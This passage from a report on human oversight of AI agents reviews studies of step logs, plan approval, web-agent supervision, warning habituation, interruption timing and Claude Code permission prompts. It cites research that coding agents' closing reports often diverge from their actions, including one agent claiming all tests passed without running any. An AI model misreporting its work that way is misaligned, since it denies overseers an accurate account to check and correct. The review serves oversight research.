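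Still, across the whole experiment, people caught silent defects about equally often before and after a visible failure. The results give no evidence that one visible mistake will keep a user careful for long.

### Do step logs help people catch errors?

These studies suggest that a log seldom makes people suspicious of a plausible result. Technology workers who had a detailed log and were told to look for errors caught about half of the wrong answers, and a much better log did not raise that figure. But every participant in the Magentic-UI studies had a log, so the studies don't show how many more errors people would have missed if they had seen only the answers.

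*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) did include a group that saw only the answers, although it studied a chatbot's reasoning and not an agent's actions. Five groups of 25 people judged a model's answers to hard school-leaving problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong. The group that saw only the answers accepted 57% of them and judged 54% correctly. The group that also saw the model's reasoning accepted 65% and judged 60% correctly.

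In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, seeing the reasoning raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 76%, while acceptance of wrong answers, calculated from the same table, rose only from about 53% to 55%. They conclude that reasoning persuades people without informing them, but these figures are slightly more favourable than that. The reasoning helped people recognise good work but not bad work, and a maker who wants users to stop errors needs to help them recognise bad work. The only display that noticeably reduced acceptance of wrong answers, to about 47%, gave arguments both for and against the answer.

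People may also miss errors because they read the agent's summary instead of its log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared summaries with logs in 5,851 real sessions with coding agents. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical closing report made four claims. On average, the report referred to about 9% of what the agent had done. Reports matched the agent's actions when it had followed its plan, but when it had departed from the plan, they tended to resemble the plan more than the actions.

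That finding covers only programming and rests on a coarse measure that sorts every action into one of six types. If consumer agents write reports in the same way, their reports make the reasonable-process mistake worse. A user who judges the answer by the process would be reading a tidied account of that process, and the account would be least accurate when the agent had done something unexpected. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed although it had not run any.

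The full log is often better than the summary for catching errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 72% of failed runs contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. The study looked at agents, not human readers, but it shows that the log often contains the evidence needed to catch an error.

The best argument for keeping logs is that a person who already suspects a problem has a reason to search them and some idea of what to look for. In *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026), 20 people answered multiple-choice questions about what a coding agent had done, where it had gone wrong and why. With an ordinary text log, they got 76% right and took an average of 100 seconds per question. With a visual version that showed how the steps were connected, they got 95% right and took 44 seconds.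 The researchers built the visual version and wrote the questions, so the results may overstate its advantage. But even with the text log, people could answer most of the questions correctly once someone had asked them.

Liu, Sra and colleagues (2026), in *ReUseIt*, went further and told six people that a web agent had failed at its tasks. All six found problems by going through screen recordings and the agent's list of steps, but this took about 15 minutes for three tasks, and they were often unsure what had caused a failure. They then spent about as long rewriting the agent's instructions, which raised its success rate by only around five percentage points.

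So the log becomes useful to the buyer of the Sunday tickets once they read the confirmation email and see the wrong day. They can then find the step where the agent opened the calendar, learn whether it misread the request or found Saturday sold out, and decide whether to ask for a refund or give different instructions next time. They are much less likely to notice the error from the log before they pay.

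A maker who wants people to catch errors in time should therefore put less effort into describing the agent's steps and more into raising justified doubts. Showing the agent's assumptions in the requirements list is a promising way to do this. A note such as "I could not find the child's price and estimated it" gives users something specific to check, in a place where they are already looking. This works only if the agent knows it has guessed, so it would not help when the agent misreads a calendar.

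Pausing the agent to show each step may also help a little. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, a 2026 study of a spreadsheet agent called Pista, 16 people used both a version that paused for review after each important change and one that did everything at once. People and the software together found an average of 2.12 problems per session with the pauses and 1.75 without them. People also explained the agent's work in more depth when it paused. But they completed about half of the requirements with either version, and one participant said that trusting the tool more meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough".

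## Supervising a web agent while it works

In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants checked an agent's work after it had finished. Someone who supervises an agent live can still change the outcome, by correcting its plan before it starts or by stopping and redirecting it while it works. Experiments with web agents suggest that people catch different errors at these two points, and that a design can improve supervision at one without improving it at the other.

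### Fewer problems, but not a better rescue

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways of overseeing an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The study had 48 participants and used a live web environment. It describes oversight strategies by their delegation structure (how the person and the agent divide the task, including who leads) and engagement level (how closely the person is involved). An agent can lead the task and still keep its user closely engaged, for example by proposing each click and waiting for approval. A user who writes out every step and then leaves has led the task but isn't engaged while it runs.

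The choice of strategy more reliably affected how many problematic actions people were exposed to than how well they corrected them. The agent took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but people's success at intervening once such an action was visible did not improve as much.

Prevention and rescue are therefore separate effects, and a maker has to measure both. If $o$ is the share of tasks in which the agent does something wrong, and $s$ is the share of those in which the user puts it right, the share of tasks left with an uncorrected error is

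$$u = o \times (1 - s)$$

Suppose an agent goes wrong in 40% of tasks and its users correct half of the errors, so 20% of tasks end badly. A plan that halves the errors lowers this to 10%, and so does a better display that raises the correction rate from 50% to 75%. But users with the better display have to deal with twice as many errors as users with the plan, and if they stop watching, 40% of their tasks end badly instead of 20%.

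A plan can make users look worse at correcting errors even when it leaves fewer errors uncorrected. In an invented example, an agent makes 40 errors in 100 tasks. Twenty are obvious, and users correct 80% of them. The other 20 are subtle, and users correct 20% of those, so they correct 20 of the 40 errors in total. If planning removes 15 of the obvious errors and five of the subtle ones, users will correct seven of the remaining 20. The correction rate falls from 50% to 35% although users are just as careful, and the number of uncorrected errors falls from 20 to 13. Any maker who compares correction rates between two designs could be misled in this way.

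Chen and colleagues also found that intervention depended both on the controls people had and on whether they could recognise, while the agent was working, that a risky moment called for their judgement. The drivers in Victor's study had the same problem, even though they had a brake pedal and a clear view of the obstacle. Participants' opinions were a poor guide to the best design, since no strategy scored best on every subjective measure.

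### Does agreeing a plan first give control?

An agent that shows its plan and waits for approval seems to put the user in charge. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. Each person did six everyday tasks with a GPT-3.5-turbo agent in a simulation instead of on real websites. One group could edit the agent's plan, a second could approve or change each action as the agent carried out the plan, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

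Three of the six starting plans had flaws. The table shows how often the task ended correctly.

| Task | Starting plan | No involvement | Edits plan | Approves steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set and change alarms | Good | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
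| Book return flights | Good | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Most participants used their controls. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one plan, and of the 124 who could approve steps, 114 changed at least one action. But the overall averages did not differ significantly.

The currency task shows what a plan review can catch. The user wanted two exchanges, but the plan put both into one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so the second exchange was never made. Approving steps didn't help, because each step looked fine and the interface offered no way to add another. Only people who could edit the plan could fix the error, and most of them didn't. The error broke a formatting rule specific to this system, which participants had learned in a short tutorial, so the result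 probably understates how well people would spot a more ordinary error, such as a missing ticket.

Editing also damaged good plans. In the alarm task, the success rate fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not approve the steps. Asking people to review a plan also invites them to change it, and changing a correct plan is the planning equivalent of a false stop.

The researchers asked all participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Among the 127 people who could not edit the plan, about 87% of the answers about flawed plans were "yes", a figure calculated from the paper's group averages. Being able to edit made people less confident in the plan but no better at telling good plans from flawed ones. Planning also added to their mental effort and frustration. One participant said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

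He and colleagues conclude that plausible plans mislead people into trusting the agent. That is fair, but their measure is harsh on the participants. It counts trust in the flawed credit card plan as a mistake, although the agent completed that task correctly 78% of the time with no help. A good plan can also lead to a bad result. The plan for the trip to Japan was flawless, and about four in five people trusted it, but the agent then chose an itinerary that did not match the request.

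The researchers examined 717 cases in which the agent had a high-quality plan, and about a third still ended wrongly. In nearly half of those failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but filled in a detail incorrectly. In the earlier Sunday ticket example, "Choose the date and add two adult tickets" is a good plan, but the user could approve it after careful thought and still get tickets for the wrong day.

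GPT-3.5-turbo was already old when the study came out, and current agents carry out plans far more reliably, so these failure rates are a poor guide to today's products. The findings about people are more likely to still apply, because newer models write plans that are at least as plausible, and someone skimming one learns no more than before about what the agent will click.

This experiment measured a different outcome from that of Chen and colleagues, who linked plans to fewer problematic actions, which may explain why the results seem to disagree. An agent can avoid a problematic action and still fail the task, and a plan may help by limiting what the agent does, even if the user doesn't improve it. The newer result deserves more weight for consumer agents because it comes from a live web environment. Neither experiment suggests that approving a plan prepares people to catch an error later.

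### When the website is trying to mislead

Some errors start with the website. An online shop may pre-tick a box that shares the customer's data, or make an optional account look compulsory. Researchers call such manipulative designs dark patterns. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues built 16 mock websites, each with a different dark pattern. They asked 22 people to complete eight tasks themselves and supervise OpenAI's Operator on the other eight, without telling them that the study was about manipulation.

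Participants watched a recording of Operator at work rather than supervising it live, and they could pause the video. Letting it continue counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

The paper reports that supervision improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its results show an improvement in only ten. People did worse when supervising in two tasks, and in the other four everyone avoided the trick either way. The average avoidance rate rose from 72% to 85%. Each task's rate comes from about 11 people, so one person can change it by about nine percentage points.

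It is also unclear how much of the credit belongs to the supervisors. In an earlier phase, the researchers had tested Operator by itself. It avoided 11 of the manipulative designs and stopped to ask for confirmation at the other five, which makes those five the best test of human judgement:

| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
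| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration made to look compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Supervisors did much better with the first two designs, but at least half of them fell for each of the other three. Many people see creating an account as a normal part of using a website, so they have no reason to object when asked to create one.

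Much of the improvement came from people ending the task. They often quit when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so avoided manipulations they had not identified. Stopping can be the right decision even when the supervisor doesn't know what is wrong. But unlike skipping a video, stopping a shopping agent leaves the person with a task to finish. Every website in the study contained a manipulative design, so the study could not measure how often people would stop a harmless task.

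Supervision also had drawbacks. After each task, participants were asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative. They answered "no" 59% of the time when working alone and 66% of the time when supervising. People followed the path the agent had chosen and ignored the rest of the page. After the agent picked a product, one participant said, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the website and decided they might be too small. The recording probably made this worse, because viewers could not scroll down or open another tab.

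The screen layout divided their attention further. One panel showed the agent's plan in text, and the other showed the web page as the agent acted on it. Most people looked back and forth between the two, and some read only the plan. Eight said they had to switch between the panels and often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, since the text described its actions without giving reasons. Guessing also takes attention away from the page, so a person working out why the agent picked the cheapest item can miss a ticked box at the bottom.

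Tang and colleagues suggest putting explanations on the web page itself, next to the item they concern, so users would not have to look in two places. They did not test this. An explanation can also draw attention to what the agent detected and away from what it missed, so the benefit is far from certain.

### A researcher playing the agent

In a third study, *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a researcher played the part of a web agent. Twenty Apple employees typed requests into a chat window and watched what they believed was software carrying them out on Airbnb or Apple's online shop. The researcher operated the mouse and keyboard from another room, which let the team place chosen errors in otherwise realistic tasks.

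Each participant had six tasks. In one, the request was ambiguous, such as a trip to "Springfield". In another, the agent got stuck in a loop looking for something it could not find, such as a waterfront home or a yellow iPad mini. In a third, it seemed to be working normally but made the wrong selection, such as choosing other dates when the participant had asked for a home from 1 to 5 September. Two others involved a risk, either a payment or a conversation with a stranger, and the remaining one went smoothly.

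Many participants pressed the interrupt button when the agent made a mistake or got stuck, and they commonly wanted to give it a new instruction afterward. One wanted to tell it to forget about yellow and carry on. A stop button alone would not have served them well. Participants also wanted to go back one step instead of starting again, and suggested that the agent show where it had chosen between alternatives so they would know how far to go back.

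The wrong dates are very similar to the Sunday tickets, but the study does not report how often participants caught them. Cheng and colleagues wanted to collect reactions and preferences, and they encouraged people to think aloud as they watched, which gave participants good reason to pay attention. Participants doubted that they would watch so closely at home, since doing so would save little time. One called the interrupt button "definitely not enough" for someone who isn't looking at the screen all the time.

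Programmers who already work with agents may behave similarly. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 17 of them, most at a single company, and reports that their tasks were small enough to make live monitoring optional.

The Apple participants were much clearer about when they wanted the agent to ask them something:

- **Before anything irreversible.** They wanted to approve a purchase they could not cancel. One was happy for the agent to log in and enter the payment method without a word, as long as it stopped before the final click.
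- **Before contact with another person.** When the agent opened a customer service conversation, one participant found it "a bit scary" and wanted to be asked whether this was a good time.
- **When the request had several meanings.** Here people disagreed. Some wanted the agent to make a sensible guess if little depended on it. Others feared that a wrong guess would hide an option they didn't know about.
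- **On an unfamiliar website.** One participant wanted to go step by step when registering a bus card for the first time, although little was at stake.

The amount of money mattered too. One participant thought people would soon let an agent pay for a pizza without asking them first, but would hesitate to let it make larger purchases.

These wishes are reasonable, and they are good evidence of which interruptions people would tolerate, but they are weak evidence of which ones would work. The buyer of the Sunday tickets got the first wish, a pause before the final click, and still approved the wrong day. The participants were also colleagues of the researchers, and technology workers who had seen or used agents before.

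Participants also wanted the agent to alert them if something went wrong while they were away. An agent could plausibly do this when it is stuck in a loop, but not when it has chosen the wrong dates and has not detected the mistake.

### Approving a plan or approving steps

Some of the Apple participants always wanted to see a plan, and one described it as "a way of checking that I was correctly understood". Others cared only when the task was long, risky or new to the agent. Several also wanted the agent to tell them if it later departed from a plan they had agreed to. The main weakness of approving a plan is that the agent may not follow it.

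Approving steps has a different weakness, as the currency task showed. A person who looks at one action at a time cannot easily see that another is missing. Here is how some possible mistakes with the museum tickets would appear to someone who reviews only the plan, and to someone who reviews only the steps:

| Mistake | In the plan | In the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent misreads the request as "Sunday" | Visible, if the plan names the day | Visible, if the step names the day |
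| Plan has one ticket instead of two | Visible | Each step may look correct |
| Agent plans for Saturday but clicks Sunday | Not visible | Visible, if the step names the day |
| Saturday is sold out, so the agent chooses Sunday | Not visible | Visible, but easy to accept |
| Website adds a donation in advance | Not visible | Visible, if the user sees the whole basket |

Calling a mistake "visible" means only that a careful reader could find it. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people approved every action on the trip to Japan, and more than three quarters of those trips still ended up wrong. Even so, this was the experiment's clearest success for step approval, and the main support for their view that involvement during execution helps more consistently than involvement in planning. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* reports that people caught errors during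 pauses, which lends that view some support.

Approving a plan takes one decision, while approving each step can take dozens. If a ticket purchase takes 40 actions and each approval takes five seconds, the user spends three minutes and 20 seconds on approvals, which may be longer than buying the tickets by hand. It therefore makes sense to use the plan to settle what the user wants, and to save step approval for actions the user cannot undo and choices the plan left open. Many of the Apple participants asked for something close to this.

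A maker could also have software compare the approved plan with what the agent does. If the plan is for Saturday but the basket contains tickets for Sunday, the agent would pause and show the two days side by side. The user would no longer have to remember the plan and watch the page for differences. None of these experiments tested such a comparison, and it could only be as good as the plan. "Buy two museum tickets" is consistent with any day, so the plan would have to specify "two adult tickets for Saturday 12 December", and the user would have to read it.

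## Security warnings and the timing of interruptions

Even a prompt that shows Saturday next to Sunday fails if the user clicks "Allow" without reading it. Web browsers had this problem long before agents did. When a page looks dangerous, the browser blocks it with a full-page warning, and the user must leave or click through. Browsers can record the user's choice, so these warnings provide the largest body of field evidence on interruptions that people can dismiss.

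### Twenty-five million warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox over about two months. A malware warning means a site may install harmful software, and a phishing warning means the site may be a fake built to steal passwords. An SSL warning means the browser cannot confirm that the connection is private. The table shows how often people clicked through the warnings.

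| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all the malware warnings were correct, so leaving the page was almost always the right decision. People left after about 93% of the warnings in Firefox and 77% in Chrome, so these figures are close to hit rates. They show that people can respond well to an interruption that is rare, alarming and usually correct.

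Click-through rates had been higher in laboratory studies, at between 55% and 80% in two earlier experiments with a similar Firefox SSL warning. In one of them, 46% said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Volunteers who supervise a test agent may be careless for the same reasons, although being told to look for errors encourages them to be more careful.

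SSL warnings are harder to interpret because many are false alarms caused by badly configured websites. Akhawe and Felt could not tell the false alarms from real attacks, so clicking through a warning may have been a mistake or a sensible decision.

Part of the gap between the browsers also arises because Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. If someone leaves one suspect site and visits another nine times, Firefox records one click-through in two warnings (50%), and Chrome records nine in ten (90%). The same thing happens when a user chooses "always allow" in an agent. Later approvals are not counted, so users look more careful than they are.

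Extra clicks did little to deter people. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users dismissed theirs more often. Firefox's SSL warning took three clicks, and 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as many times as necessary. If so, a second "Are you sure?" prompt will rarely prevent a mistake like the purchase of the Sunday tickets.

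Of the people who clicked through Chrome's SSL warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds. The most common type of SSL error had the highest click-through rate, 82%, compared with 57% for expired certificates, and people also dismissed it faster. This fits the idea that people pay less attention to warnings they see often, but it may instead be that an expired certificate is more surprising on a site that used to work. People clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings, so a maker should not put the decisive detail behind a link.

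### Safer behaviour without better understanding

Google's Chrome team then tried to improve the SSL warning, as Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). The team wanted people to understand the danger and, failing that, to act safely anyway. They replaced technical terms with short, plain sentences. They also made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to proceed behind the word "Advanced". They call this second approach opinionated design.

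One-question surveys, with 7,537 responses in total, tested whether people understood the warning. One question asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. With the new text, 49% correctly chose "A hacker might read your email" over "Your computer might get malware", up from 38% with the old text. With only two answers to choose from, 49% is no better than guessing. Another question asked what a hacker could see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website. Only 18% picked bank statements, whichever text they saw, and most people thought everything on the list was at risk.

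Behaviour changed much more. The team showed different warnings to users of test versions of Chrome and measured adherence, the share of warnings after which people did not proceed.

| Warning | Adherence |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design in grey | 58.3% |
| New text, new design in yellow | 53.3% |

The new wording raised adherence by about one percentage point, and the new layout raised it by 26. After Chrome released the grey version to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so the effect was not just novelty. But most users saw no more than one SSL warning a month, which makes this weak evidence about a prompt that appears several times a day.

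It is also unclear whether the new design made people better at telling an attack from a false alarm. It may only have made them more willing to leave, which is a change in criterion rather than sensitivity. That is a reasonable aim when a bank account may be under attack, but it could be a nuisance when the user asked for the purchase. Suppose 40 of 1,000 payments are wrong, and a prompt with a bright "Go back" button raises refusals by 25 percentage points for wrong and correct payments alike. The prompt would stop 10 more wrong payments and 240 more correct ones.

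Felt and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have missed the hidden link and switched browsers, which they could not measure. A frustrated agent user can choose "always allow", which is easier than switching browsers.

### What repetition does to attention

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated signal. One theory is that the brain forms a model of a stimulus when it first appears and compares later stimuli with that model. If they match, the brain suppresses its response, and the person relies on the model instead of looking again. Users don't choose to do this, so telling them to pay attention may not help much.

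In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used brain scans to watch habituation develop. Their abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015), reports a "dramatic drop" in activity in the brain's visual areas after only the second exposure to a warning. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better.

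Several of the same researchers then followed people for longer in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018). In the first experiment, 15 people lay in a scanner for about half an hour a day on five consecutive days and saw 40 different warnings, each four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The others varied, appearing with a symbol, on a red background, with a jiggle or with a zoom.

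Attention to the warnings fell within each session and across the week, but it fell more slowly for warnings that changed. On the first day, people's eyes fixed on an average of 9.1 points in each three-second view. By the fifth day, the average was 7.4. Attention recovered only partly overnight, and on the last day the scans showed no significant recovery.

Nobody sees 160 warnings a day in ordinary life, and people who look less at a warning may still heed it. The second experiment addressed both problems. For three working weeks, 102 students used their own Android phones to download and rank three apps a day from an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students were told to reject any app that requested any of four specific permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and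 they passed a quiz on these four before they began.

| Permission warning | Risky apps rejected at the start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always looked the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changed its appearance | 87% | 76% |

The students saw fewer than five warnings per weekday, and about a third of those called for a refusal. A shopping agent's user would probably meet real errors much less often. The students still cared about the rule at the end, when they rated their concern about the four forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones. Presumably, they had often not taken in what was on the screen.

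The changing warning prevented about two thirds of the decline. Vance and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which each warning reduces the odds of rejecting the next risky app by a constant proportion. Leaving aside recovery after a break, the odds after $n$ warnings are

$$\text{odds}_n = \text{odds}_0 \times e^{bn}$$

where $b$ is −0.027 for the fixed warning and −0.012 for the changing one. A starting rate of 87% means odds of about 6.7 to 1. After 71 warnings, the average number each student saw, the formula gives 50% for the fixed warning and 74% for the changing one, close to what happened.

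So changing the appearance of warnings slows habituation but doesn't stop it. If the decline had continued at the same rate, the students who saw changing warnings would also have reached 55% after about 142 warnings, or six weeks, but the experiment ended too early to test this. A coding agent can generate 142 prompts in far less than six weeks.

Habituation may not be the whole explanation. Students who installed a risky app came to no harm, so they could have learned that the warnings did not signal real danger. But this was equally true for both groups, and one of them remained much more careful.

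Habituation to everyday notifications can carry over to a security warning that looks like them. An agent's approval request on a phone may look like any other message, so a maker can't prevent habituation just by keeping its own prompts rare.

### Making people handle the decisive words

Another approach is to make the user do something with the important text before the risky button works. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested several ways of doing this. They paid people to review online games, one of which appeared to need a software installation. The publisher was listed as "Microsoft" for some participants and "Miicr0s0ft" for others. The Sunday tickets are similar because one wrong word was in plain view.

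A later experiment tested the same designs after heavy repetition. People repeatedly clicked "Yes" on one dialog for 150 seconds, while a line of text in it counted their clicks. Then the line changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. The last column shows how many people pressed "No" the first time the instruction appeared.

| Design | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from "Microsoft" | Noticed the new instruction after repetition |
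|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog | 61% | 63% | 14% |
| Yellow text on black | 39% | 65% | 15% |
| Animated highlight and a delay | 31% | 60% | 59% |
| Sweep the mouse across the text | 36% | 56% | 58% |
| Retype the text | 32% | 60% | 73% |

With the ordinary dialog, people were almost as likely to install fake software as genuine software. Their ability to tell the two apart, measured by the signal detection statistic $d'$, was about 0.06. When they had to retype the publisher's name, $d'$ rose to about 0.70, and they still installed the genuine software nearly as often. This is better than a general increase in caution, which would have reduced genuine installs too.

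The coloured text worked well when people first saw it but was useless after repetition. A designer who tests a new prompt for only one afternoon could easily adopt one that fails within a week.

Forcing people to act takes time. The median time for a first mouse sweep was 37 seconds, mostly because people had to learn how to do it. With practice, this fell to under five seconds. In the installation experiment, sweeping reduced fake installations, but its advantage over the ordinary dialog was statistically significant only when it was combined with the animated highlight. Retyping was the slowest design.

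In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated the test with different amounts of exposure. More repetition of an ordinary dialog cut to a third the share of people who noticed the change. Repetition had no such effect with the two designs that made people interact with the text. A delay alone is therefore a weaker safeguard than requiring that interaction.

The repetition experiments used an artificial task with nothing at stake. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) added money in a study of 1,236 people. Participants earned a small bonus for dismissing false alarms and lost everything they had accumulated if they dismissed a real warning. They made fewer wrong choices when money was at stake, and fewer still when the bonus was larger. The first loss also made people slightly more careful, though perhaps only briefly. This resembles the short-lived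 alertness that Dissanayake and colleagues saw after a programming agent visibly failed.

For the museum booking, the user could type the day shown on the tickets before paying. Someone who types "Sunday" has at least read the word. They might still not connect it with Saturday, and it is easy to copy a word mechanically, as people do with a card number.

It might be better to ask "Which day did you want?" before the basket appears. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this kind of design, which they call cognitive forcing, with an AI that gives advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. In one version, people made their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion. In others, they had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it.

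These designs reduced but did not eliminate people's reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with showing only the suggestion and an explanation. People tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the designs may be least useful to people who rarely check suggestions. The study did not follow people over weeks, so it does not show whether they would start answering automatically.

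Committing first makes more sense for a few important details than for every action. A user can easily name the day, the number of tickets and a maximum price, and software could then check these against the basket. But someone who has already typed "two tickets for Saturday" in the request will reasonably wonder why they have to answer again.

### Choosing the moment

A good prompt can still arrive at a bad time. In *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (2002), McFarlane distinguished four ways of interrupting someone. An agent's maker could use any of them:

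- Immediate: the prompt appears at once and demands an answer.
- Negotiated: a signal shows that the agent is waiting, and the user decides when to respond.
- Mediated: software estimates how busy the user is and picks a moment.
- Scheduled: requests arrive at set times, as in an hourly digest.

In McFarlane's experiment, thirty-six people tried all four methods of interruption. They played a computer game in which they had to catch figures jumping from a building, while a separate matching task kept interrupting them. No method was best for everything. When people could choose when to respond, they did well at the game but sometimes left the matching task too long. When they had to respond immediately, they did the matching task promptly but made more mistakes overall. McFarlane favoured letting people choose the moment unless small delays matter.

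A payment page usually fits that description. The agent can stop, show a badge and wait until the user has finished the email. Negotiation is safe only if the agent waits for as long as the badge is showing.

To find the least disruptive moments to interrupt people, Bailey and Iqbal measured pupil size as a sign of mental effort during tasks such as editing a document (*Understanding Changes in Mental Workload During Execution of Goal-Directed Tasks*, 2008). Effort dropped between subtasks, and dropped further between larger parts of the work. These are natural moments to interrupt because people have less to hold in mind and less to reconstruct afterwards.

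Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the Need for Attention-Aware Systems*, interrupted 50 people either during tasks or between them. When interrupted during a task, people took 3% to 27% longer, made twice as many errors and were more annoyed than when interrupted between tasks. These errors were in people's own work, not in their responses to the interruptions, so a prompt timed to avoid disrupting their work may still get a careless answer.

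There is some evidence that timing also affects how people respond to warnings. Vance worked with Chrome engineers to show security messages at quieter moments, such as after a video had ended or while a page was loading. He told the security company Pindrop that people were significantly less likely to ignore the messages at those times. Pindrop's article gives no figures for the size of the effect. A browser can also find such pauses more easily than an agent whose user has moved to another device.

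An agent has to consider breaks in the user's work, such as the end of an email, and breaks in its own task, such as when the shopping basket is full but not yet paid for. These will rarely coincide. If the agent can wait, it should pause at a break in its own task, where the user has something complete to check, and prompt the user at a break in theirs. That requires either software that predicts when the user is free or a signal mild enough to ignore for a few minutes.

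The recent agent experiments tested only some of these ideas. The spreadsheet agent Pista paused at boundaries in its own work, and He and colleagues let people approve individual steps, but neither study varied the timing of prompts relative to the user's other work. None of the agent experiments described so far tested prompts that change their appearance, made people retype the decisive detail, or asked them to commit to an answer before seeing the agent's choice. The evidence for using these designs in agents comes from studies of browsers, phones and AI that gives advice.

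| Design and what researchers tested | Effect on behaviour | Cost in time or annoyance | Did it survive repetition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent safe choice, hidden risky one (Chrome's SSL warning) | Adherence rose from 31% to 58% in the experiment | Some users may miss the link to proceed | Yes for several months, but with rare warnings |
| Plainer wording alone (same warning) | Adherence rose from 31% to 32% | None measured | Not tested |
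| Coloured text (installation dialog) | Fake installations fell from 61% to 39% | No forced delay | No |
| Retyping the text (installation dialog) | Fake installations fell from 61% to 32% | Slowest design | Yes, within one short session |
| Sweeping across the text (installation dialog) | Fake installations fell from 61% to 36%, not significant alone | 37 seconds at first, under five with practice | Yes, within one short session |
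| Changing appearance (app permissions) | 76% of risky apps rejected after three weeks, against 55% | Not measured | Partly, for three weeks |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer (meal choices) | Less reliance on wrong suggestions | Lower user ratings | Not tested over weeks |
| User chooses when to respond (computer game) | Better performance at the main task | Some late responses | Not tested over weeks |
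| Interrupting between tasks (computer work) | Half as many errors in the user's own work | The prompt has to wait | Not tested over weeks |
| Pausing after important changes (spreadsheet agent) | 2.12 problems found per session, against 1.75 | The agent stops for each review | Not tested over weeks |

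## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. It edits files on a developer's computer and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do anything from listing a folder to erasing a disk. Under its original settings, it asked for approval before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), an outside survey of agents' safety features, adds that it needed permission to read files outside the folder it started in.

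A prompt like this gives the user most of what they need to intervene effectively. They only have to notice that the command is dangerous and decide not to run it. Developers are also better able than most people to understand a command, so if asking users to approve every step works anywhere, it should work here.

### Ways around the prompt

The main drawback is constant interruption. One developer told Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, that the agent stopped being faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A developer can escape by writing an allow-rule, a standing permission for every command that matches a pattern, or by starting the agent in a bypass mode that switches off almost all prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for how many had done so by June 2026:

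| What users had done | Share |
|---|---|
| Written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Allowed every shell command | 5% |
| Allowed a whole programming language, such as Python | 43% |
| Used bypass mode, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% of users |
| Started in bypass mode | 25% of interactive sessions |

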